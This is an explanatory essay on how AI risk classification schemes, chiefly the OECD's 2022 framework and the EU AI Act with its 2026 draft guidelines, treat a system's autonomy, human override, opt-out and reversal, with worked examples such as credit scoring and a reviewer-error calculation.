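# Action autonomy, human override and opt-out in the risk classification of AI systems

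## How autonomy and the human role enter a risk classification

A risk classification sorts AI systems into categories, or risk classes, according to the harm they could do. A system's class usually determines the duties that apply to it. A company may have no duties, or it may have to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, test the system and keep records, or keep it off the market. Legislatures have written some of these schemes into law. Regulators and international organisations have drawn up others, many of which are only advisory.

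Most of the questions in a classification concern what could go wrong, and for whom. A bad recommendation to a sentencing judge, for example, can do far more harm than a bad restaurant recommendation. But a wrong output does no harm until someone or something acts on it, and questions about autonomy are meant to establish whether a person could notice the mistake before that happens. The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) follows similar reasoning. It treats systems that act without human involvement as a particular concern in activities whose disruption would have serious consequences, and wherever human rights are at risk.

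A human check justifies a lower risk class only if the person checking finds the system's mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that putting a person into the process does not by itself produce better outcomes, and that organisations should not use that person to deflect accountability for what the system decides.

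### From decision support to human out of the loop

Action autonomy is the degree to which a system can act on its output without human involvement. The usual scale has four steps, and an email spam filter can fall at any of them.

- Decision support: the filter labels a message as suspicious and leaves it in the inbox. The reader can use the label or ignore it.
- Human in the loop: the filter proposes to delete the message, and deletes it only if the reader agrees.
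- Human on the loop: the filter lists the messages due for deletion at midnight. They go unless the reader objects.
- Human out of the loop: the filter deletes messages as they arrive, and the reader never learns that one of them was a job offer.

The OECD's names for these steps are no, low, medium and high action autonomy.

The filter is equally accurate at every setting, but the settings differ in what happens when the reader does nothing. Someone on holiday loses no mail under the first two settings, but loses every wrongly flagged message under the other two. Risk therefore depends heavily on whether the human is "in" or "on" the loop. Having a human "in" the loop is not always safer, because delay sometimes causes the harm. An emergency brake that waited for the driver's consent would be useless, and Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, note that a review step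 can similarly delay urgent medical decisions.

The idea of a scale of automation comes from work on underwater robots. In the 1970s divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a machine to work alone on the sea floor, so engineers divided the job between a computer and a remote human operator. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how these operators worked under different degrees of automation, and their ten-level scale became the standard reference.

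*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, gives a later version of the ten levels. At the lowest level the system gives no help. At the next three it offers a full set of options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At the fifth it acts once the user approves, and at the sixth it gives the user a limited time to veto. From the seventh level up it acts without waiting for approval. These top levels differ mostly in whether the system reports to the user afterwards every time, on request, or only if it decides that a report is necessary.

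The OECD traces its shorter scale to a typology that Endsley published in 1987 for aviation. Four steps are easier to apply than ten, but the shorter scale leaves out how long a person has to veto an action, so "on the loop" covers both someone with a month to object and someone with half a second. It also leaves out whether anyone finds out what the system did, which a person must know to undo it.

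A single scale of autonomy cannot show that a system automates some stages of a task more than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. For example, recruitment software might read 1,000 applications and show a manager the best 50. No person reads the other 950, even though the tool looks like decision support because the manager chooses freely among the 50.

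A system's level of autonomy can also change in use. The EDPS argues that if staff accept a recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, regardless of how the manual describes it. The tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong is called automation bias. The EDPS would have organisations presume a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and supervise the system as if it were acting alone. On that approach, determining a system's level of autonomy requires observing how staff use it.

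### Override, live correction, opt-out and reversal

Classification schemes often include criteria for whether somebody can stop, avoid or undo what a system does. These are separate powers, held by different people, and they stop being available at different times. A bank's fraud detector that freezes suspicious accounts illustrates these differences.

The person who operates or supervises the system, here an analyst at the bank, holds the power to override it. The analyst can reject the freeze before it takes effect, replace it with a milder measure, or stop it while it is in force. Overriding requires the authority to intervene as well as the technical means. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could watch and comment, but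 as the EDPS points out, it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, and so could not override the algorithm.

Live correction is an override made while the system is acting, in time to prevent the harm. The same analyst can make one only in the seconds between the alert and the declined payment, and only if they are at the desk and paying attention. The EDPS considers this the stage at which oversight can matter most. It is also the hardest to staff. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", and the FAA's standard warns that attention declines during monitoring, in experts as well as novices. Operators may also lack the knowledge to intervene. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the pilots had controls in their hands when an automatic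 system pushed the nose down, but according to the EDPS, poor training and limited transparency left them struggling to override it.

The people affected by a system, rather than its users, decide whether to opt out of it. In the OECD's example of credit scoring, the users are bank employees and the people affected include the consumers they assess. A customer has to opt out before the system processes their case. No bank could sensibly offer an opt-out from the fraud detector, since fraudsters would use it to avoid detection. Where an opt-out exists, its value depends on the alternative. A customer who can avoid automated screening only by closing the account has very little choice.

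Reversal comes last, after the output has taken effect. The customer usually has to ask for it, but the bank, or in a dispute an ombudsman or a court, has to carry it out. The bank can unfreeze the account and refund the charges, but it cannot put the customer on the flight they missed because the card did not work. How much a reversal repairs depends on the kind of harm, and for a physical injury it may repair nothing.

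Having one power over a system is therefore poor evidence of having another. Staff can have full authority to override a system even when the people subject to it can neither avoid it nor appeal its decisions. Similarly, a generous appeals process cannot stop a self-driving car from hitting a pedestrian.

### Where a scheme counts the human role

Answers about autonomy and control can enter a classification at four places, and the same fact weighs differently at each.

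The human role first matters in deciding whether a rule applies at all. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in some circumstances, not to be subject to automated decision-making. If a person really makes the decision, the case may fall outside that right. Because the right either applies or it doesn't, disputes are about how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

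A scheme can instead turn the answers into points, as Canada's impact assessment for government systems does. The human role then has less influence than it would under a threshold, because other answers can outweigh it. Suppose a system gets 60 points for its possible effects and loses 10 because staff can override it. The override changes the system's class only if a class boundary lies between 50 and 60.

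Under an exemption, a system is presumed to belong in a regulated class, and its maker has to show why it should not. In the United States, some medical software is exempt from regulation as a device partly because a clinician can review the basis for its recommendation. This resembles the threshold question, except that any doubt about the clinician's role counts against the maker.

Finally, a system's risk class can determine what human control is required. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, quoted by Kandikatla and Radeljić, requires human oversight of high-risk systems to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Kandikatla and Radeljić's own scheme also ties oversight to risk. It assigns a human on the loop to low-risk systems and a human in the loop to medium- and high-risk systems, and for sensitive or critical uses it adds a "human in command", who keeps ultimate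 authority over the system. In aviation, a much older FAA standard similarly advises designers to let automation do no more than suggest a preferred option for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk.

When human control is a duty, a system's risk class determines the human role, whereas a threshold, score or exemption uses the human role to determine the risk class. A scheme that does both can leave a system in the wrong class. For example, a system may be classed as low risk because a reviewer checks its output, even though the low class does not require a reviewer. The company can then cut the post, and the system stays in the low class unless someone reclassifies it. The obvious fix is to make the reviewer a condition of the class, so that the class lapses when the reviewer goes.

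If a company can escape a rule by naming a human reviewer, it has a reason to name one whether or not that person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. Meaningful human involvement requires all four, and they are far harder to verify than the presence of a named reviewer. A company has no such incentive when oversight is mandatory and does not affect its classification.

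### What a reviewer does to the number of errors

The number of errors left after human review depends on the quality of the review. For example, a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 of them wrong. A reviewer looks at all 1,000, catches a share *c* of the 20 errors, and wrongly changes 1% of the 980 correct outputs, which creates 9.8 new errors on average. The expected number of errors left is 20 × (1 − *c*) + 9.8.

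| Reviewer | System errors left | New errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Catches 80% | 4 | 9.8 | about 14 |
| Catches 20% | 16 | 9.8 | about 26 |

The better reviewer removes nearly a third of the errors. The weaker one leaves more than there were at the start, and would have done less damage by approving everything unread. The break-even point is a catch rate of 49%. Both reviewers would earn the same tick on a form with one box for human review. (Field studies and experiments on real reviewers suggest that the weaker one is no caricature.)

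The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a human reviewer to improve its results. Suppose the system made only 5 errors in 1,000 outputs. A reviewer who corrected all five but still introduced errors into 1% of the correct outputs would leave about 10 errors, twice as many as the system alone.

All of this assumes that every decision is either right or wrong, that a caught error becomes a correct decision, and that a wrongly changed output becomes an error. It also assumes that the reviewer's rates stay constant from the first case to the last, that review costs nothing and causes no delay, and that every error does equal harm.

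That last assumption often fails, sometimes in ways that strengthen the case for review. In cancer screening, a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary second appointment. If each of the system's errors did ten times as much harm as each error the reviewer introduced, the total harm would be 200 units without review and about 170 with the weaker reviewer, so even that review would be worth having.

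The assumption that the reviewer sees every case matters just as much. If the system passes on only the 100 cases where it is most uncertain, and those contain 15 of the 20 errors, the weaker reviewer catches 3 errors and spoils fewer than 1 correct output. That leaves about 18 errors, slightly fewer than with no review. This assumes that the reviewer does as well on the doubtful cases as on the rest, which is optimistic, since doubtful cases tend to be hard for people too. It also assumes that the system can detect when a case is beyond its capabilities. The EDPS lists this among the common false assumptions about oversight, because a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed unless its designers have built in a way to hand the case over.

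## The OECD framework: rating autonomy and the choice to opt out

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, published its classification framework in February 2022, after about two years of work by more than 60 experts. It is essentially a long questionnaire for describing an AI system under 37 criteria, which cover the people it affects, its economic setting, its data, its model and the task it performs. Only two of these directly concern human control. One is action autonomy. The other, "optionality and redress", is about whether people can avoid the system's output or do something about it afterwards.

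### What the two criteria record

The autonomy criterion has four levels, from a system that only advises to one that acts with no person involved. The OECD's warning about the top level covers what it calls critical functions, such as running elections, providing medical care or supporting the financial system. A system can operate in a critical sector without performing a critical function. The OECD's example is software that records working hours in a hospital.

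The warning has no consequence in the framework. A fully autonomous system that controls a power grid gets the same autonomy rating as one that picks the next song. The difference between them appears under another criterion, and readers have to combine the two answers themselves.

Optionality is the degree of choice that people have over whether a system affects them. The OECD lists four possibilities: users cannot opt out of the output, they can opt out, they can challenge or correct it, or they can reverse it afterwards. Several of these can apply at once. For example, someone refused a mortgage may have been unable to opt out of the credit score but still have the right to dispute it.

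Elsewhere in the framework, "users" means the people who work with a system, and "impacted stakeholders" means the people it affects. The definition of optionality covers both groups, but the four answers mention only users. On a literal reading, a bank clerk's freedom to ignore a credit score would count as an opt-out even if the customer had no way to opt out.

The final wording improves on the OECD's June 2021 draft, which had only three answers. The last was that users can "override or correct" the output, which is something a supervisor does. The final version replaces "override" with "challenge" and adds reversal. But in a two-page summary, the OECD (2022) asks only whether users can opt out and whether they can challenge or correct the output, so anyone working from the summary would miss reversal.

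### A description without a risk class

The OECD offers the framework as a way to describe systems, and none of these answers puts a system in a risk class. The framework leaves out the measures that organisations take to reduce risk, but the OECD suggests that a risk assessment could later combine the descriptions with information about those measures.

In its 2021 draft, the OECD had gone further. It thought the answers could feed a basic risk assessment without extra information, and it illustrated how to separate the lowest risk level from everything above it. In this example, some answers, called "showstoppers", ruled out the lowest level on their own, including that a system performed a critical function or directly threatened someone's life, liberty or housing. The remaining answers contributed to a cumulative score.

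No level of autonomy was a showstopper, and neither was the lack of an opt-out. A system that acted entirely by itself on people who could not avoid it could therefore still be rated low risk if its other answers were good enough. Many answers had no fixed effect on the score, and the assessor had to judge them case by case. Among the answers on autonomy and optionality, these were low autonomy and the ability to correct or contest an output.

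The OECD dropped this illustration from the final version but kept the draft's list of criteria that risk schemes typically use: how serious and how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, and optionality. Autonomy is missing from the list, which is odd given the warning about high autonomy. This may be because autonomy affects how likely an error is to get through, so a scheme could count it under the likelihood of harm. The history of optionality helps to explain why it has its own entry.

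### Harm and dependence

The OECD relates optionality to "switchability", a term it takes from the AI Ethics Impact Group. The engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, led this group of mostly German researchers. One member, Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE, later co-chaired the OECD's expert group and helped draft the framework.

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) proposes a matrix that rates a system by how much harm it could do and how much the people affected depend on the decision. The matrix has five classes, with stricter requirements in each higher class. In class 0 there is no need to consider ethics, and in class 4 nobody should use an algorithmic system for the decision.

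The matrix classifies each use of a system, so the same software can fall into different classes. A program that ranks applications could pick the winners of a photography competition, choose tenants for one of many private landlords, or allocate a city's only emergency housing. The potential harm is greater for the tenants than for the photographers. Dependence is greatest in the last case, because a homeless applicant has nowhere else to apply. Requirements on such a matrix can rise in steps, from investigating complaints afterwards, to constant monitoring and expert review of the design, to allowing only systems whose reasoning people can follow.

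Another member of the group, Tobias Krafft, had already worked with the computer scientist Katharina Zweig on how to regulate algorithmic decisions. In *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, written for the federation of German consumer organisations, Krafft and Zweig (2019) proposed looking at systems together with their social setting. *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making* (Krafft, Zweig and König, 2022) then added agency theory, which deals with relationships where one party relies on another that knows more and may want something different, roughly as a loan applicant relies on a bank. The paper sets out ways to hold the organisation to account and uses a risk matrix to match these measures to different applications.

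The argument for counting dependence as a risk factor is that people who can stop using a system can protect themselves. The Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe*, which uses a different risk matrix, applies this reasoning to a dating app. The app's results are hard to interpret, which makes the system itself high risk, but the app is still in the green area because its users have chosen to use it and need not fear physical or financial damage.

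This example does not show how much weight the choice should get, because the low potential for harm supports the same conclusion. There are also reasons to give choice less weight. People tend to leave a system only once they realise that it is treating them badly, which is hard to notice when the system is opaque. One person's choice may also do nothing for anyone else. For example, a passenger can agree to ride in a self-driving car without the consent of nearby pedestrians.

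### The credit-scoring example

The OECD applies its framework to four systems, starting with one that scores people's creditworthiness. The system combines rules written by experts with data such as repayment histories, and produces a score that helps determine whether a customer gets a loan. The OECD classes it as affecting a critical function, with possible effects on equality, property, and economic and social rights. It describes the bank employees who use the system as "amateur", meaning they have no training in it. The OECD rates the system "low autonomy" and "not optional / cannot opt out".

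The credit-scoring system's autonomy rating is hard to reconcile with the OECD's definitions. A system with low autonomy acts once a person agrees, while one with no autonomy only advises. The OECD describes the scoring system as a recommendation engine that helps to gauge an applicant's creditworthiness. If it gives a clerk a score and the clerk is free to lend anyway, it has no autonomy under these definitions.

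The right rating depends on how the bank uses the score. Suppose an applicant scores 540. At one bank, a clerk reads the score alongside the applicant's payslips and makes a decision (no autonomy). At a second, the software drafts a refusal and sends it when the clerk clicks "approve" (low autonomy). At a third, the software sends the refusal at the end of the day unless the clerk stops it (medium autonomy). An online lender's software refuses the applicant within a second (high autonomy). The OECD's rating is correct for the second bank, but its description of the system doesn't indicate that it meant this arrangement.

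The best evidence for the rating is that the OECD also records the system as combining several "tasks and actions", which might mean that it does more than advise. But the OECD could have recorded this only because the system performs two tasks, forecasting and reasoning, even if it takes no action.

The other examples suggest that the OECD used "low" loosely, for anything that advises people. It also gives a "low" rating to GPT-3, an early large language model, when used for creative writing, even though the writer can discard anything it produces. It rates a factory-management system "medium" and AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, "high". It rates none of the four examples "no autonomy".

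All of this assumes that the clerk is free to depart from the score. If the bank forbids its staff to lend to anyone who scores below 550, a score under that threshold determines the outcome and the clerk only passes it on. The EDPS would treat even heavy reliance on the score as a reason to presume automation, and European law has its own test for when a score counts as a decision, which was at issue in the SCHUFA case. The OECD's experts, by contrast, removed "decisions" from the standard list of things an AI system produces, because in their view deciding is for humans. This is defensible as a principle about responsibility, but it describes the online lender poorly.

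The "cannot opt out" rating is better supported. The OECD counts switching to another AI system as opting out, so a customer could opt out by moving to a bank with a different scoring system. But its definition also includes what people lose by switching, such as access to financial services, and anyone who avoided every credit score would probably have to do without a mortgage. Neither the rating nor the example covers redress, for example whether a customer can correct a wrong repayment record or get a refusal reversed.

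Together, the answers describe a system that performs a critical function and that customers cannot avoid, with an untrained clerk checking its scores. On the AI Ethics Impact Group's matrix, it would score high for dependence and probably fairly high for harm. A scheme that gave credit for human approval could still lower the system's risk class because of its "low autonomy", without anyone establishing that the clerk could recognise a bad score.

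### Whether people agree on the answers

During a public consultation in June 2021, the OECD asked people to test the framework through an online survey. It received more than 850 responses, of which 151 were complete, each classifying one of seven systems. The people who finished included civil servants, academics, company staff and at least one of the framework's drafters. For 24 of the 37 questions, the OECD measured consistency as the share of responses that were the same and reported the results. The survey had separate questions on the level of autonomy and the degree of human involvement, which the framework treats as one criterion.

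| Question | Possible answers | Average agreement | Agreement if answers split evenly | Uncertain or blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of autonomy | 3 | 56% | 33% | 10% |
| Degree of human involvement | 3 | 58% | 33% | 15% |
| Optionality | 2 | 78% | 50% | 25% |

These percentages are not directly comparable because the number of possible answers differs. Agreement cannot fall below 50% when there are two possible answers, but it can fall to 33% when there are three. A rough correction is to measure how far each figure is from an even split, as a share of the distance from an even split to full agreement. This gives (56 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3), or 34%, for autonomy, 37% for human involvement and 56% for optionality. Agreement is therefore still highest for optionality after the correction.

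Other problems are harder to correct. Only seven people classified one of the systems, and small groups agree more by chance. If seven people answered a two-way question by tossing coins, the larger side would contain about 66% of them on average. A quarter of the answers on optionality were uncertain or blank, compared with a tenth on autonomy. If the agreement figures exclude these answers, counting all respondents would remove most of the gap. The most common answer would then come from just under 60% of respondents on optionality and about half on autonomy.

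It is fairer to compare each question with others that had the same number of answer options. The OECD reports agreement for 14 questions with three options, and only the data quality question had lower agreement than autonomy. Optionality ranked third for agreement among the nine questions with two options. So people seem to find autonomy unusually hard to judge, even after allowing for the number of options.

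Of the 26 people who classified credit scoring, more than three-quarters agreed on optionality, but no answer on autonomy attracted more than half. Respondents probably disagreed on autonomy because they had to guess what the bank does with the score. The type of system is a less likely cause, since the OECD found that specific applications, including this one, generally produced more consistent answers than general-purpose ones such as voice assistants. For AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, agreement was high on autonomy and low on optionality. It clearly chooses its own moves, but it is hard to say what opting out of a Go program would involve.

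High agreement would not have shown that the answers were right. If all 26 people had chosen "low" for the credit-scoring system, they would have matched the OECD's rating but contradicted its definitions. The survey also tested simpler versions of both criteria than the OECD published. The published versions have four possible answers each and would probably have produced less agreement, since people usually agree less when they have more options.

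The OECD still kept autonomy as a full criterion. Where answers were inconsistent, it added a note that the criterion applies only if objective and consistent information is available. The question about whether a system could displace workers has this note, with agreement of 64%, but autonomy does not, although agreement on it was lower, at 56%.

### CSET's test and the question of reversal

An earlier test had been more encouraging about autonomy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University ran it around the start of 2021, asking workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to classify AI systems with an interim version of the framework. CSET's director of data science, Dewey Murdick, co-chaired the OECD's expert group. According to notes posted by the OECD (2021), 38 people classified three systems each. CSET checked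 whether their answers were correct as well as whether they agreed with each other, and a majority chose the right level of autonomy for all but two of the systems.

This is compatible with the later survey, in which average agreement on autonomy was 56%, because a majority can be as small as 51%. The people who completed CSET's test may also have been those who coped best with the framework. People who gave up on the OECD framework accounted for 48% of all partial responses, compared with 10% for those who gave up after reading the alternatives CSET tested alongside it.

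CSET also noticed that the framework lacked a question about whether anyone can reverse a decision. In notes the OECD posted, CSET recommends considering one because policymakers would find it intuitive and because it matters for both a system's impact and its autonomy. A music app that plays the wrong song without asking does almost no harm, because the listener can skip it, but the same level of autonomy is far more dangerous in a system that can delete the only copy of someone's medical records.

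The OECD's June 2021 draft still had no question about reversal. The final version covers it only as one of the four answers on optionality, which records whether users have the power to reverse an output. CSET had asked the broader question of whether reversal is possible at all. The autonomy criterion does not mention reversal, so a system whose actions nobody can undo can get the same autonomy rating as one with an undo button.

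The OECD says its analysis of the survey builds on *Classifying AI Systems*, a CSET study by Catherine Aiken. The OECD has since published separate work on AI agents, but its page for the framework still presents the 2022 version, with no mention of a revision.

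## The EU AI Act: why adding a human does not lower the class

Unlike the OECD's framework, the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, attaches legal duties to its risk classes. It bans a few practices and imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. A person's power to override a system matters when the EU decides which uses of AI are high-risk, but it has almost no effect when a company classifies its own product.

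The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. If a software firm sells a CV-screening tool to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The provider classifies the tool, but any human reviewers work for the deployer.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the article's current wording, as amended in 2026.

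One way an AI system can be high-risk is under product safety law. It must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as those on machinery, lifts and medical devices, or be such a product itself. Those laws must also require the product to be assessed by a third party before sale. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives the example of software that times a lift's doors. The software may qualify even if it is meant only to improve efficiency, because a malfunction could injure someone. A smart thermostat would not qualify if its failure would only cause a cold room or a larger bill.

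The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Only specific uses within each area count. Education has four, including deciding who gets a place and evaluating what students have learned.

Neither route includes a test of how autonomously the system acts.

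### How override and opt-out affect the list

Autonomy does matter when the EU changes the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission can add a use if it falls within one of the eight listed areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. Article 7(2) gives eleven criteria for judging that risk, including human control, the ability to opt out and whether outcomes can be reversed.

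- Autonomy and override: how far the system acts autonomously, and whether a human can override "a decision or recommendations that may lead to potential harm".
- Dependence: how far the people who may suffer the harm depend on the outcome, in particular because practical or legal reasons mean that they cannot reasonably opt out of it.
- Correction and reversal: how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome, given the technical means available. Outcomes that adversely affect health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible".

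Related criteria cover imbalances of power between the deployer and the people affected, and whether EU law already gives those people effective redress. The Act assigns no weights to the eleven criteria.

The dependence criterion is close to the AI Ethics Impact Group's "switchability". Unlike the OECD's answers on optionality, it clearly refers to the people who may be harmed, not the staff who use the system.

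The Commission may not treat an outcome as easily reversible if it infringed someone's rights, even when reversing it is technically easy. This is reasonable because a family whose benefits are wrongly stopped may miss the rent, even if the payments are restored a month later with arrears. But the Commission can add a use to the list only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, so almost any outcome serious enough to justify adding a use will count as hard to reverse. The ability to reverse a system's decisions is therefore unlikely to keep a use off the list.

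The Commission applies the same criteria when it considers removing a use. It can remove one only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and the removal does not reduce the overall level of protection.

A provider cannot apply these criteria to its own product. For example, exam-marking software might let a teacher change any mark with one click. That would be relevant evidence if the Commission were reconsidering whether exam marking belongs on the list, but it does not change the class of the software, which is high-risk because exam marking is on the list.

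### Human involvement in the draft guidelines

The European Commission set out this position on 19 May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The guidelines would not be binding even in final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

The main argument, in paragraph 70 of the draft, is that a listed system is high-risk because of its intended purpose. Adding a human reviewer changes neither the purpose nor the area of use, so it cannot change the class. Article 14 requires human oversight for systems that are already high-risk. The law firm Freshfields calls this one of the draft's most significant clarifications.

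The argument has a gap, because the Act's definition of intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use". A provider could reasonably argue that "for use only by a trained reviewer who reads the whole file" is such a condition. Paragraph 71 partly addresses this by allowing human involvement to count as evidence for an exemption. If people make the assessment themselves, that helps to show that the software does only clerical or preparatory work. But a provider cannot make a system "low risk" simply by requiring human involvement.

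### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system need only meet one of four conditions, though the Commission reads all of them narrowly. Systems that are high-risk under product safety law cannot use this exemption.

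The first exemption covers narrow procedural tasks. In the draft's example, software at an immigration office may scan visa files, convert them to text, put them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it hides documents, labels them "useful" or "less useful", or suggests what the official should do next. Similarly, software may sort school applications by the grade each child is applying for, but not judge whether the child is suitable.

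A system can also be exempt if it improves work that a person has already finished. It might polish a drafted text, flag contradictions in a completed report or link a decision's conclusions to the evidence. The result must stay materially the same, so software that checks a plan and produces a substantially different one does not qualify.

The Commission wants improvements to leave people's rights and economic position unchanged, which is an awkward limit for software that looks for mistakes. If the software finds that a caseworker misread a payslip, correcting the error may turn a refusal into a payment. Flagging the error may be acceptable because the caseworker decides what to do about it, but the draft leaves this unclear.

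The exemption for detecting patterns in past decisions allows the software a more substantial role. It could flag that a teacher's marks are out of line with earlier grading, or that a public authority has treated similar benefit claims differently. It may look only at completed assessments, and it may not work out new criteria from old decisions and propose a new outcome. It also may not replace or influence the original assessment "without proper human review". The Commission takes "proper" to mean meaningful and comprehensive, and expects the reviewer to consider the evidence behind the original decision alongside the software's findings. This is the only exemption that mentions human review, and it is the closest the Act comes to lowering a system's class because of good human review, but it applies only if a person made the original assessment.

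The last exemption covers preparatory tasks, such as indexing, searching or linking files before an assessment begins.

All four exemptions leave the assessment of the case to a person. A provider does not qualify for one by having a person check the system's assessment.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must record the system's purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which condition it meets and why it does not profile people, and then register the system in an EU database. Authorities can examine the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Naming a human reviewer does not lower a system's class, but a provider may still benefit from describing the system's task as minor.

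### Recommendations and profiling

Whether a task is preparatory often depends on whether the software provides general information or a specific recommendation, a difference the draft explains in paragraph 108. When an official is deciding a claim for public benefits, software that supplies the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and internal guidelines may be exempt. Software that evaluates the particular claim or recommends refusing it is not exempt, because the European Commission considers that such output plays a decisive role in the decision.

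The official is equally free to disagree with the software in both situations. The Commission looks at the output, so it does not have to determine how independent the official really is, which would be much harder to check.

The line can still be hard to draw, because which legal provisions are "relevant" depends on the facts of the claim. If the software shows the official the rules on fraud for one claimant and the rules on hardship for another, that selection may influence the official's decisions, even though the software has recommended nothing.

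A system that profiles people cannot be exempted, however modest its task. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, economic situation, behaviour or performance at work. Only grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. Customs software that assesses a shipment's risk from its route and container number is not profiling, because it evaluates goods.

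The person profiled does not have to be the person whose case is being decided. In one of the draft's examples, a company uses software to spot departures from its past hiring decisions, which could qualify for the pattern-detection exemption. But the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it remains high-risk.

Osborne Clarke points out that systems for recruitment, credit assessment, migration and law enforcement usually involve some profiling. The exemptions may therefore rarely apply in practice to many of the most important uses.

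Credit scoring shows that the AI Act does not classify systems by their autonomy. The four banks in the previous section used systems at four different levels of autonomy on the OECD's scale. Under the Act, all four systems would be high-risk if they score individuals, because assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the list of high-risk uses and the score evaluates the person's economic situation.

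### Systems made of several parts

A provider might try to avoid the high-risk class by dividing a system into parts that look harmless. Suppose a benefits office uses one program to read income figures from payslips, another to add up each household's income, and a third to sort claims into "over the limit" and "under the limit". The first two tasks look clerical, but together the three programs very nearly decide the claim.

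Under paragraph 75 of the draft, such a combination counts as one system if its joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. The parts then lose any exemption they would have had alone. However, a part can remain exempt if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the assessment. A program that only sends claimants an acknowledgement might qualify.

Paragraph 75 also covers agentic systems, in which AI components coordinate and carry out linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Read literally, paragraph 90 goes further and removes a component's exemption just because the component belongs to a complex interconnected system, such as an agentic one, even if that system does not materially influence a decision. Paragraph 90 cites paragraph 72, which is about the meaning of "natural persons", but the Commission probably meant paragraph 75,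 in which case that paragraph's narrower rule should apply.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for software companies, wants the Commission to revise paragraph 90 and two other paragraphs on intended purpose. Its response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), argues that together they effectively abolish the category of general-purpose AI system. The draft would treat a general-purpose system as intended for high-risk uses unless the provider's materials consistently exclude them. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promotes them. BSA wants contract terms to carry more weight, and customers who put a general-purpose system to a high-risk use to take on the provider's duties.

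### What Article 14 requires

Once a system is classed as high-risk, Article 14 requires it to be designed so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

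- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

These abilities cover override, live correction and some forms of reversal. They all belong to the people who oversee the system. Article 14 gives no opt-out to the people affected by the system, although the General Data Protection Regulation has a separate rule on automated decisions.

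Article 14 covers the information and authority needed for meaningful human involvement, and to some extent the competence, but it does not mention the time needed. An employer could give a recruiter good training, a clear explanation of every ranking and full power to reject it, but also 400 applications to review in one morning. One could reasonably argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system at that speed, but the article sets no minimum review time and no minimum share of errors that the reviewer has to catch.

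The strictest requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

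### Nominal reviewers and real ones

Under the Act, human review does not affect a system's class and is required only after classification. A company therefore cannot avoid the rules by naming a reviewer, or use one to get a lower class and then eliminate the position.

The timing of classification also supports the Commission's approach. A provider must classify a system before selling it. The provider can call for a human reviewer in the instructions, but it cannot know whether the supermarket chain will give that person enough time to review each application properly.

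The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights group, has asked the European Commission to revise its draft guidelines. The group objects that some of the examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can remove a system from the high-risk class, and it wants more emphasis on automation bias (CADE, *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*).

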